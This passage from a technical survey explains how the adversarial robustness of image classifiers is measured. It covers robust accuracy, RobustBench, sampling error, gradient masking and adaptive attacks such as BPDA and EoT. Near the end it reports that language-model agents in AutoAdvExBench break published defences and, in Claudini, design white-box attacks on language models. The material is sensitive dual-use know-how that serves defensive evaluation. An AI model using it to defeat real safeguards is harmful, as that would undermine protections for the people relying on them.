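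Scionis and colleagues looked for the best combination of minimum-norm attacks for a given number of queries. Their pool included APGD_min, a version of APGD that adjusts ε during the run as FMN does. They used an algorithm to choose the combinations on 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, then compared them with AutoAttack on 13 others. At the usual ℓ2 budgets, the combination with 12,000 queries gave a robust accuracy 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack on average. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 15.5% with the combination and 20.3% with AutoAttack. In ℓ1, the average advantage over AutoAttack was 0.6 points. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points, usually with fewer queries.

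AutoAttack therefore remains a sound default for an ℓ∞ claim at one budget, but it can fall noticeably short in ℓ2. The new combinations contain only white-box, gradient-based attacks, so they are unreliable for a model whose gradients may be useless. A tester who suspects that problem should add Square, and one who is testing a new defence should also design an adaptive attack.

The numbers in brackets in the table show how Scionis and colleagues' combinations divide 4,000 queries per image. With a larger budget, most of the extra queries go to random restarts and targeted runs.

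| Access to the model | Norm | About 1,000 queries per image | 4,000 queries or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | ℓ∞ | APGD, with both cross-entropy and the ratio loss | AutoAttack for one budget; APGD_min (3,200) and FMN (800) for many budgets |
| Parameters and gradients | ℓ2 | DDN | APGD_min (1,600), PDGD (1,400) and ALMA (1,000) |
| Parameters and gradients | ℓ1 | APGD | APGD_min (2,900), PDPGD (800) and FMN (300) |
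| Parameters and gradients | ℓ0 | σ-zero | σ-zero (3,200), PDPGD (600) and FMN (200) |
| Scores only, or gradients that may be useless | ℓ∞ or ℓ2 | Square, with its schedule shortened to fit | Square with 5,000 to 10,000 queries |
| Predicted class only | Any that the attack supports | Transfer attack | Decision-based attack |
| None | Any that the attack supports | Transfer attack from one surrogate model | Transfer attack from several surrogate models |

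## How the loss of accuracy is measured and reported

After an attack, the test images fall into three groups: those that the model misclassified from the start, those that it misclassifies only because of the attack, and those that it still classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which has two common definitions that differ in how they treat the images misclassified from the start.

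### Attack success rate

Cinà and colleagues define the attack's success rate as the percentage of all test images that the model misclassifies within the perturbation budget, including those it misclassifies without any change. This rate equals 100% minus robust accuracy.

Jung and Szyller use only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack:

success rate = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy.

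The choice can reverse a ranking, as these two hypothetical models show.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy | 57% | 52% |
| Success rate over all images | 43% | 48% |
| Success rate over initially correct images | 40% | 35% |

Model A gives more correct answers under attack, but it loses a larger share of its original accuracy, 38 of 95 points compared with 28 of 80 for the other model.

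Real models show the same reversal. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, an index page that carries RobustBench's model list from March 2025, includes a CIFAR-100 classifier that mixes an ordinary network with a robust one and has 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy. A robust network from 2020 on the same list has 69.15% and 36.88%. The mixed classifier is better on both measures, yet attacks succeed on 54.6% of the images it initially classifies correctly, compared with 46.7% for the older network. The mixed classifier gets many more images right, and many of the additional ones are easy to attack.

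This success rate can even fall because a model gets worse. If model A misclassified the fragile 38% of images before any attack, its clean accuracy would fall to 57%, its robust accuracy would stay at 57%, and the success rate would be zero.

The choice of denominator matters less when several attacks are run on one model, because clean accuracy is the same for every attack and both definitions rank the attacks in the same order. When comparing models, robust accuracy and clean accuracy together are clearer than either success rate. Targeted attacks need separate figures, because if the model gives a wrong answer other than the target, the attack has failed but the model is still wrong.

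### Robustness-perturbation curves and the median

A robustness-perturbation curve plots robust accuracy against ε. It starts at clean accuracy, where ε is zero, and falls as the budget grows.

Some papers reduce the curve to the median size of the smallest perturbation that the attack found for each image. If images that the model misclassified before the attack count as size zero, the median is the budget at which the curve falls to 50%. If the tester leaves those images out, it is the budget at which the curve falls to half of clean accuracy, which for model B would be 40%. Like the success rate, the median therefore depends on whether those images are counted. It also has no finite value if the attack fails on more than half of the images counted.

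Suppose two models classify the same five images correctly, and an attack finds these smallest perturbations, in units of 1/255:

- Model C: 1, 2, 9, 10 and 11.
- Model D: 6, 7, 9, 20 and 30.

Both models have a median of 9/255 and a robust accuracy of 60% at 8/255, but their curves are quite different elsewhere.

| Budget | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 60% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 60% | 60% |
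| 12/255 | 0% | 40% |

The area under the curve takes every budget into account. It equals the average smallest perturbation, which is 6.6/255 for model C and 14.4/255 for model D. Most of model D's area comes from the images whose smallest perturbations are 20/255 and 30/255, well beyond the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Cinà and colleagues point out that the area also depends on clean accuracy, so it is not a fair way to compare models whose clean accuracies differ.

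The full curve of accuracy against ε doesn't show which images fail, so two models with identical curves can fail on different images. Each point is an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy at that ε. The bound depends on the attack, and the ranking of attacks can change with ε.

### RobustBench

Robust accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because the budgets, attacks and test images often differ. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fix all three in *RobustBench*. They use the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-100. They run AutoAttack themselves rather than relying on the developers' results. For ImageNet, they use a fixed random set of 5,000 validation images.

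The benchmark accepts only models that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero. A model that rounds its inputs to a few levels can have zero gradients everywhere, which leaves the tester with weaker gradient-free attacks.
- The model has no random components. Random components make gradients noisy, and the answer for one image can change between runs, so robust accuracy needs a different definition.
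- The model does not run an optimisation loop to classify an image. Computing a gradient through such a loop is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder, without making the model much more robust. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but prefer a narrower benchmark with reliable results. A new entry also needs a public paper and, normally, the trained model.

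AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness within these rules, so it raises a warning when Square lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. Square is a black-box attack and should not beat white-box attacks. When it does, the gradients are probably misleading. This happened with the CIFAR-10 defence whose robust accuracy AutoAttack cut from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%. Running Square from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it further, to 7.40%.

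For this reason, RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. Including these results can change the ranking. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, adds an operation to an adversarially trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. On CIFAR-100, the modified network had a robust accuracy of 44.78% under AutoAttack, about two points more than the original network. According to RobustBench, APGD then lowered this to 42.25% by using a smooth approximation of the added operation when computing gradients. This is slightly below the original network's 42.66%.

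The table lists the top models from the March 2025 list on Ecosyste.ms. WideResNets are convolutional networks whose names include their depth and a width multiplier, and Swin-L is a transformer. The last two columns show results for MeanSparse, with the AutoAttack figures from Bunzel.

| Track | Leading model | Clean | Robust | MeanSparse under AutoAttack | MeanSparse, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
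| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Swin-L (2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

MeanSparse would lead every track under AutoAttack alone. By the lowest known figures it is second on three tracks and third on ImageNet.

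The leaderboard has changed little since then. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists the same leaders for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ and for CIFAR-100, and in July Bunzel found no RobustBench model newer than 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports higher results outside the leaderboard, with 74.97% on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 86.06% in ℓ2 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from AutoAttack alone, so they are more directly comparable with MeanSparse's AutoAttack column than with the leaders' lowest known results.

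A high rank on the RobustBench leaderboard also doesn't prove that a model's training method is better, because the models differ in size and training data. The leaderboard marks models that used extra real images, but it mentions synthetic images only in a note. Several of the top CIFAR-10 models are listed as having no extra data, although they trained on 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times as many as the real training set contains.

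### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the images that a model could face, so another sample would give a slightly different robust accuracy. For a robust accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With 1,000 images and an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is ±3.1 points. It falls to ±1.4 points with the 5,000 images of RobustBench's ImageNet test and to ±1.0 with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. For the success rate over initially correct images, the sample size is the number of those images, so the margin is usually wider.

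Small samples can hide the effect of a stronger attack. The tutorial on the Ecosyste.ms page tests a CIFAR-10 model on 50 images with two of AutoAttack's four attacks and gets a robust accuracy of 52%. On the full test set, all four attacks give 59.53%. Adding attacks can't raise robust accuracy on the same images, so the difference must come from the choice of images. With 50 images, the 95% confidence interval is about ±14 points.

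*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a reduced AutoAttack on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images, and its robust accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. It tests its baselines in the same way, so comparisons within the paper are fair. Comparing its results with leaderboard figures is unfair, because many neighbouring models differ by about half a point.

### Two models on the same images

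When two models are tested on the same images, adding up their separate sampling errors usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference between their robust accuracies. Some images are easy for both models and some are hard for both, and the difference comes only from the images on which exactly one model is robust.

Suppose model E is robust on 520 of 1,000 images and model F on 490. Treated as two independent samples, the difference is 3.0 ± 4.4 points, which is inconclusive. The paired result depends on how often the models disagree:

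| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both models robust | 480 | 380 |
| Only model E robust | 40 | 140 |
| Only model F robust | 10 | 110 |
| Neither robust | 470 | 370 |
| Difference, with 95% interval | 3.0 ± 1.4 points | 3.0 ± 3.1 points |

If b images favour model E and c favour model F, the standard error of the difference is √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such data, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as b to c if each disagreement were a coin toss. A split of 40 to 10 would be very unlikely, but one of 140 to 110 would not be especially surprising, with a p-value of about 0.06.

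Researchers should publish the result for each image, because readers can't test whether the difference between two models is statistically significant from their robust accuracies alone. The two leading ImageNet models on RobustBench are practically tied, with robust accuracies of 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images in 5,000. This difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the models disagreed on no other images, which is very unlikely for two separately trained networks.

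### Random starts, software and training runs

Most attacks involve random choices, so a second run can give a different result on the same model and images. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, and the largest standard deviation was 0.018 percentage points, or about two images in 10,000. AutoAttack's results are therefore repeatable, but all the runs may still miss the same adversarial examples.

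Software versions can affect measured accuracy more than the random seed does. Croce and colleagues found that the clean accuracy of the same ImageNet model differed by up to 0.16 points between versions of the PyTorch and torchvision libraries, probably because of small differences in how they resize images. This difference is larger than the gap between the two leading ImageNet models.

Training is also random, because the initial parameters and the order of the images vary. Training the same architecture twice with the same method therefore gives two models with different robust accuracies. The sampling error above is calculated for a fixed model, so it doesn't include this variation. It is enough to judge whether one trained model is better than another, but not whether one training method is better.

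If three training runs give robust accuracies of 50.2%, 51.0% and 51.8%, the average is 51.0%, with a 95% interval of about ±2 points. Many papers report only one run because adversarial training takes a lot of computation. In Jung and Szyller's results, standard adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 49.43% with correct labels and 51.31% when they gave 1% of the training images wrong labels. They report one value for each, with no spread across runs. Variation between training runs is at least as plausible an explanation for the increase as a benefit from the wrong labels.

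### The clean accuracy that robust models give up

A paper on a new defence normally reports clean and robust accuracy, but often omits the clean accuracy of the same network after ordinary training. Without that figure, a reader can't tell how much the defence reduces clean accuracy. VanillaBench, which Bunzel published in July 2026, provides this comparison for 186 RobustBench models.

For each robust model, Bunzel subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinary model from that of the robust one. He repeats this with several ordinary models, including the best and the median on the public Papers with Code leaderboards, the best up to the year the robust model was published, and one with the same architecture. The table shows the average loss in percentage points. Its last column includes only robust models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for an ordinary model with exactly the same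 architecture.

| Track | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 (30 models) |

When an adversarially trained model is compared with the best ordinary model, the gap in accuracy also reflects differences in architecture and training data. On ImageNet, the average loss is 17.9 points against the best ordinary model but 9.5 against the median one. Comparing models with the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, though data and training recipes still differ. For ImageNet, Bunzel takes the ordinary accuracies from the torchvision library's original training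 recipes rather than its improved ones, which probably makes the loss look smaller.

For 94 models, Bunzel had no published figure for the exact architecture and used the figure for a related one. These comparisons give an average loss of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which appears to be too high. The leading CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel lists as 20.21 points below its related network. That implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which is the related network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 in Bunzel's data reaches only 80.75%. The 14.0-point loss calculated from exact matches is more credible, although it is based on ten models.

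Robust models occasionally have higher clean accuracy than their reference. One WideResNet-70-16, robust in ℓ2, reaches 95.74%, which is 0.40 points above the related network that Bunzel used and also above the 94.78% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench. But the robust model is larger than the ordinary one and was trained on extra data, so its higher accuracy does not show that making it robust caused no loss. None of the nine exact matches on the ℓ2 track was more accurate than its reference.

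The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of new robust models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track rose from 84.56% in 2020 to 91.42% in 2024. The clean accuracies of the ten most robust models on that track still average 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model.

### Averages and worst cases

Robust accuracy can vary widely within a test set. Croce and colleagues broke down the results of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models by class and found large differences, with an especially large drop for deer under ℓ∞ attacks. Models with higher robust accuracy generally had smaller differences between classes, relative to their average. But some training methods increased the differences without changing the average much, which a single figure for the whole test set would not show.

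The low end of a robustness-perturbation curve also gives information about fragile images. For example, a tester could report the budget at which the attack makes the network misclassify 5% of the images it initially classified correctly. This still depends on the test set containing enough fragile images.

Jung and Szyller's audit plants fragile images in the training set instead, by giving some training images a wrong label. They call these images canaries. To choose them, the researchers first train a reference model on the correct labels. For each training image they compute the margin m between the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class, and then the score

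m − ε ‖∇m‖₁.

The score is a linear estimate of the lowest margin that an ℓ∞ attack could reach within the budget. The images with the lowest scores become the canaries, with that wrong class as their label. After adversarial training, the researchers run 20 steps of PGD towards the true label on each canary whose wrong label the new model has learned.

When 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images (500) were used as canaries, the model learned the wrong label for 337 of them (67.40%). The attack restored the true label for 307 of these, a recovery rate of 91.10%, compared with a standard success rate of 36.82%. Many canaries needed only a small change, as the attack succeeded on 61.13% of the 337 at 4/255, half the usual budget.

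The two rates measure different quantities. The standard attack alters a test image that the model classifies correctly to make the model misclassify it, while the canary attack alters a training image that the model misclassifies to make the model classify it correctly. The correction is easier because the model has learned the true class from thousands of correctly labelled images. Jung and Szyller also chose canaries close to the decision boundary and left out those whose wrong label the model had not learned.

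One control experiment helps separate these effects. It used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, with randomly chosen canaries and wrong labels. The attack still restored the true label for 52.27% of the learned canaries, compared with a standard success rate of 38.78%. These canaries were not selected for fragility, so much of the gap probably comes from the mislabelling. The model had learned only 88 of the random canaries (17.60%), so the 52.27% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

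The audit's comparison of defences also depends on the denominator. Its recovery rates are calculated only over the canaries whose wrong label the model learned, which was 337 of 500 with standard adversarial training and 490 with TRADES. On these different sets of images, the recovery rate was 91.10% for standard adversarial training and 64.29% for TRADES, which seems to favour TRADES. As a share of all 500 canaries, the attack restored 61.4% with standard adversarial training and 63.0% with TRADES. Neither denominator is clearly right, because a canary that the model never learned has no wrong answer to reverse.

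The results for certified defences are easier to interpret because each certificate applies to a single image. With randomized smoothing and 1% canaries, the average certified radius (the distance within which the certificate guarantees the answer) was 0.449 in ℓ2 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. The attack never restored a true label inside a certified radius, so the audit found no false certificate. It did find images with very weak guarantees, even though the model's robust accuracy was less than a point lower than with training on correct labels.

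## When a weak attack makes a model look robust

A model with gradient masking still has adversarial examples, but its gradients are useless to an attack. PGD fails on such a model, as it does on a robust model, which has no adversarial example within the budget. A tester who relies on PGD will therefore record a high robust accuracy for both. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) calls gradient masking and obfuscation the most common reasons for incorrect claims of robustness.

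### What masks a gradient

In the section on attacks, FGSM with ε = 0.25 moved an input of a small linear classifier from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75, 0.25). The score fell from 0.7 to −0.175, and the answer changed from "cat" to "dog".

Suppose the model first rounds each value to the nearest 0.05. A tiny change to a value doesn't affect the rounded result, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives FGSM and PGD no direction to follow. But rounding doesn't change the point (0.25, 0.75, 0.25), so that point is still adversarial. JPEG compression and other steps without a useful derivative block gradients in the same way.

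Randomness can also hide a gradient. If a model draws new random numbers for each input, the attacker computes the gradient for one draw, but the model classifies the image using another. Suppose one entry of the gradient is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the same sign as the mean only about 54% of the time. Gradients can be almost as erratic in a network without random components. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero, so a small change to the image changes which outputs are kept, and the scores jump.

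A third cause is a saturated loss. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can vanish when a network is extremely confident (see the section on attacks). Defensive distillation, an early defence, produced networks with this property.

Finally, the gradient may be misleading only near the original input. Let u be the change that a perturbation makes to the small classifier's score, and suppose a modified classifier has the score

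0.7 + u − 2 · clip(u, −0.02, 0.02),

where clip limits u to the range from −0.02 to 0.02. At the original input, the last term reverses the slope. FGSM therefore moves the wrong way, to (0.75, 0.25, 0.75), and the score rises to 1.535. The point (0.25, 0.75, 0.25) still has a negative score, −0.135. Carlini and colleagues warn that weak forms of adversarial training can defeat FGSM in this way, by making the local gradient point in a useless direction.

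### Stand-in gradients and averaging

The standard remedy for a step that blocks the gradient is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real model forwards, but replaces that step with a similar differentiable function when it computes the gradient. If the step changes its input only slightly, as rounding does, the replacement can pass the gradient through unchanged. With BPDA, FGSM finds the adversarial example for the rounding classifier. A poor replacement can make the attack fail, but it can't produce a false success because the tester checks the result on the real model.

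An attack can handle randomness with expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over many random draws before each step. In the example above, averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, which makes the sign right about 84% of the time. With 400 draws, it is right about 98% of the time.

An attack on a randomised defence must average gradients over the defence's random choices at every step. Mixup inference, a defence that blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the model's predictions, had a reported robust accuracy of 57% on CIFAR-10. The original test created several adversarial examples without accounting for the blending, then averaged them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of the full defence at every step (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). This reduced robust accuracy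 to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the blending.

Averaging also works on k-winners-take-all, although that network isn't random. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image at each of 100 PGD steps, which takes at least two million forward passes per image. Robust accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

Evaluating some defences requires both remedies. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its developers had used BPDA for the reconstruction but had not averaged over the choice of pixels. Using both, Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 15% at 8/255. Removing the reconstruction did not make the attack stronger, so they concluded that the trained network is somewhat robust, although the defence also masks gradients.

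### Checks on the attack

A tester can check for results that a working attack should produce. If a check fails, the attack is missing adversarial examples or its code contains an error. Passing a check is weaker evidence that the attack works, because each check detects only some problems.

One check is to increase the number of steps until robust accuracy stops falling. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though some models have needed a million. The settings can matter enormously. A defence called ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to make varied predictions, had a reported robust accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Its developers had run PGD for ten steps of ε/10, just enough to reach the edge of the budget in a straight line. Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack in stages:

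| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Adding more runs without changing anything else lowered accuracy by only three points, which might have suggested that 7% was close to the true value. Carlini and colleagues say that using at least ten random starting points has been effective in earlier work. Restarts help when the gradient is misleading only near the original image, as in the modified classifier above, but not when it is zero everywhere.

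The loss should also stop rising before the attack ends. A flat loss curve shows that more steps of the same kind are unlikely to help, but the attack may not have found the highest loss. For example, if the gradient is zero, the curve is flat from the start.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. When attacked at ε = 0.1, their average losses levelled off and ended 0.052 apart. Durgule contrasts these similar curves with the two networks' robust accuracies at ε = 0.2, which were 8.35% and 68.24%. But Durgule recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, where the robust accuracies were also close (72.98% and 75.26%), so the similar curves are unsurprising. The results do show that convergence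 at one ε is a poor guide to robustness at a larger ε.

Durgule also measured how much the gradient's direction changed between steps, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Early in the attack with a budget of 0.1, the similarity averaged 0.758 for one network and 0.198 for the other, although their robust accuracies were similar. Unsteady gradients alone therefore do not show that a model is robust or that it masks its gradients.

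Testing with a very large budget can reveal a weak attack, because the highest accuracy a model could truly have is known. At ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model can give only one answer for that grey image, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. Without any limit, the attacker can replace an image with one from another class, and accuracy should fall to zero. One defence based on error-correcting codes was reported to have nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which is impossible if the test is correct. At ε = 0.031, Tramèr and colleagues lowered its accuracy from a reported 57% to 5%.

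A white-box attack should also do better than one with less information, which is why AutoAttack has its warning about Square. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, since averages can hide images on which only the attack with less information succeeds. They also suggest trying random noise, with a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images, and adversarial examples made on an undefended version of the model. If any of these succeed where PGD fails, the gradients are probably misleading.

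A failed gradient-free attack is less informative. Random components can defeat it too, and a model that returns only coarse scores can defeat any attack that relies on those scores. A decision-based attack avoids the second problem because it uses only the predicted class, but it needs many more queries.

The tester can also remove the defence and attack the same network with the same settings. If the attack fails on an undefended network, something is wrong with the attack. For a defence that uses randomness, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random numbers first. The attack should then succeed, and the tester can gradually restore the randomness to see how much difference it makes.

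### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) turns several of these checks into automatic tests. It describes six ways a gradient-based attack can fail, and gives a measurable sign and a fix for each.

| Failure | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA, or another way to compute the gradient |
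| Random or jagged loss | The loss changes by at least 10% on average within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | EoT |
| Attack discards a success | The final image is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best image found |
| Attack has not converged | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger steps |
| Attack ignores part of the defence | The example fools a simplified model but not the full one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
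| Attack gets stuck | An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails | A different loss |

The tester checks a few images for the first two signs before running the main attack, because either problem would make a full run pointless. The next three signs come from the main attack. If that attack fails without showing any of them, the tester tries an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

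Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defences, with 100 test images for each. They used perturbation budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 models and 0.5 for MNIST models. The table compares robust accuracy under the original attack, under APGD with each of two losses, and under the repaired attack.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio loss | Repaired attack |
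|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

As controls, they tested an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, whose robust accuracies were 0% and 48%. Neither triggered a warning.

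APGD's automatic step size was enough to break the ensemble diversity defence, but neither the ratio loss nor cross-entropy worked on every defence. The ratio loss avoided the saturation in defensive distillation, while cross-entropy was much better against the two defences that reject suspicious inputs. For JPEG compression, both versions of APGD attacked the network without the compression step, and many of the resulting examples failed on the full defence.

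The warning signs also showed where a repair was incomplete. The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all left the model with 9% accuracy and still triggered two of them. It averaged over 2,000 samples, a tenth as many as Tramèr and colleagues used when they cut accuracy to 0.16%.

Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences whose original tests they already knew to be wrong. Their results therefore show that the indicators can diagnose known failures, but not how many unknown failures they would miss. They also tested six other models, most of them from RobustBench, and an attack with no limit on perturbation size failed on at least some images for every model. They call the robustness tests of these models unreliable, but that goes further than the evidence, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still work well within a perturbation limit of 8/255. Such a failure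 is a good reason to try another loss, but it does not show how much the reported accuracies would fall.

### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. Carlini and colleagues consider such attacks the most important part of testing a defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

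In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Talluri says in *AUTO-ART* (2026) that they broke seven defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues put the number at eight, and say the three researchers spent five times as long re-implementing the defences as attacking them.

In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test more than 50 published models. Talluri reports that robust accuracy was lower than originally claimed for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points. They used the same attack settings for every model, so many of these overestimates could have been avoided without special knowledge of the defence.

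Tramèr and colleagues took a different approach the same year, studying 13 defences individually. They chose defences from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and broke all 13. The developers of 12 replied and confirmed the results. The sample was not random, so it does not show what share of all published defences would fail. But almost all of these defences had already faced some form of adaptive attack, which had not been enough to reveal their weaknesses.

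Many of the original attacks were too complicated. One defence combined a classifier with a separate detector for each class, and its developers tried to fool the classifier and every detector at once, although an attacker only needs to fool the detector for the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, together with its detector, and lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%. In another defence, they found that only one of four terms strongly influenced the scores, and attacking that term alone worked better than attacking all four.

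The loss must also measure what the attacker wants. Some defences reject an image if its logits look unusual or change too much when the defence adds noise. An attack that only maximises confidence in a wrong answer may produce an image that is more stable under noise than a normal one, so the detector rejects it. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one such defence by altering each image until its logits matched those of a real image from another class. This reduced accuracy to 17% at 8/255, and adding EoT reduced it to zero.

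A weak attack can also damage adversarial training, because the model doesn't learn to classify the adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding k-winners-take-all or ME-Net to adversarial training made networks less robust than adversarial training alone did.

Talluri describes two papers from 2025 that report further cases of gradient masking. One found that defences which use a diffusion model to remove perturbations fail when the attacker computes their gradients correctly. The other found that TRADES can mask gradients under certain settings.

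### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that "adaptive attacks cannot be automated". No single strategy worked on all 13 defences, and for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack had been used on four of these defences, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial examples.

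The arguments against relying on a fixed set of attacks are good, but they do not rule out a program that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well language-model agents can do this. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simpler versions from a self-study course. The agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. An attack succeeds if it lowers accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on the original images.

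The agent works in four stages. It runs the defence on an image, makes the computation differentiable, tries FGSM, and then extends the attack to PGD. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on the research code, completing the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11.

Many failures came from the software rather than the choice of attack. None of the language models broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because they kept calling functions that version lacked. Other failures came from gradient masking. In one case the agent replaced a blocked step with a gradient computed from the sum of the pixels, which gave no useful direction. The agent never found a fix when a defence's gradient was misleading but not zero.

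The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports better results. A combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the simpler ones, while Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simpler defences, almost as many as Claude Opus 4, but only 13% of the research defences. Success on clean teaching examples is therefore a poor guide to success on research code.

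The scoring rule makes these percentages harder to interpret. A defence that really keeps more than half of its clean accuracy can never count as broken, however good the attack. An attack can also count as successful while missing many adversarial examples.

These scores are also from 2025 or earlier, and language-model agents have improved greatly since then. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Language models are a different kind of target, but the result shows that agents can invent effective attacks as well as run existing ones. Tramèr and colleagues' claim is too strong if it covers programs that can write new attacks. But a failed attack by an agent, like one by a person, still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

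### A hard case: training by reinforcement learning

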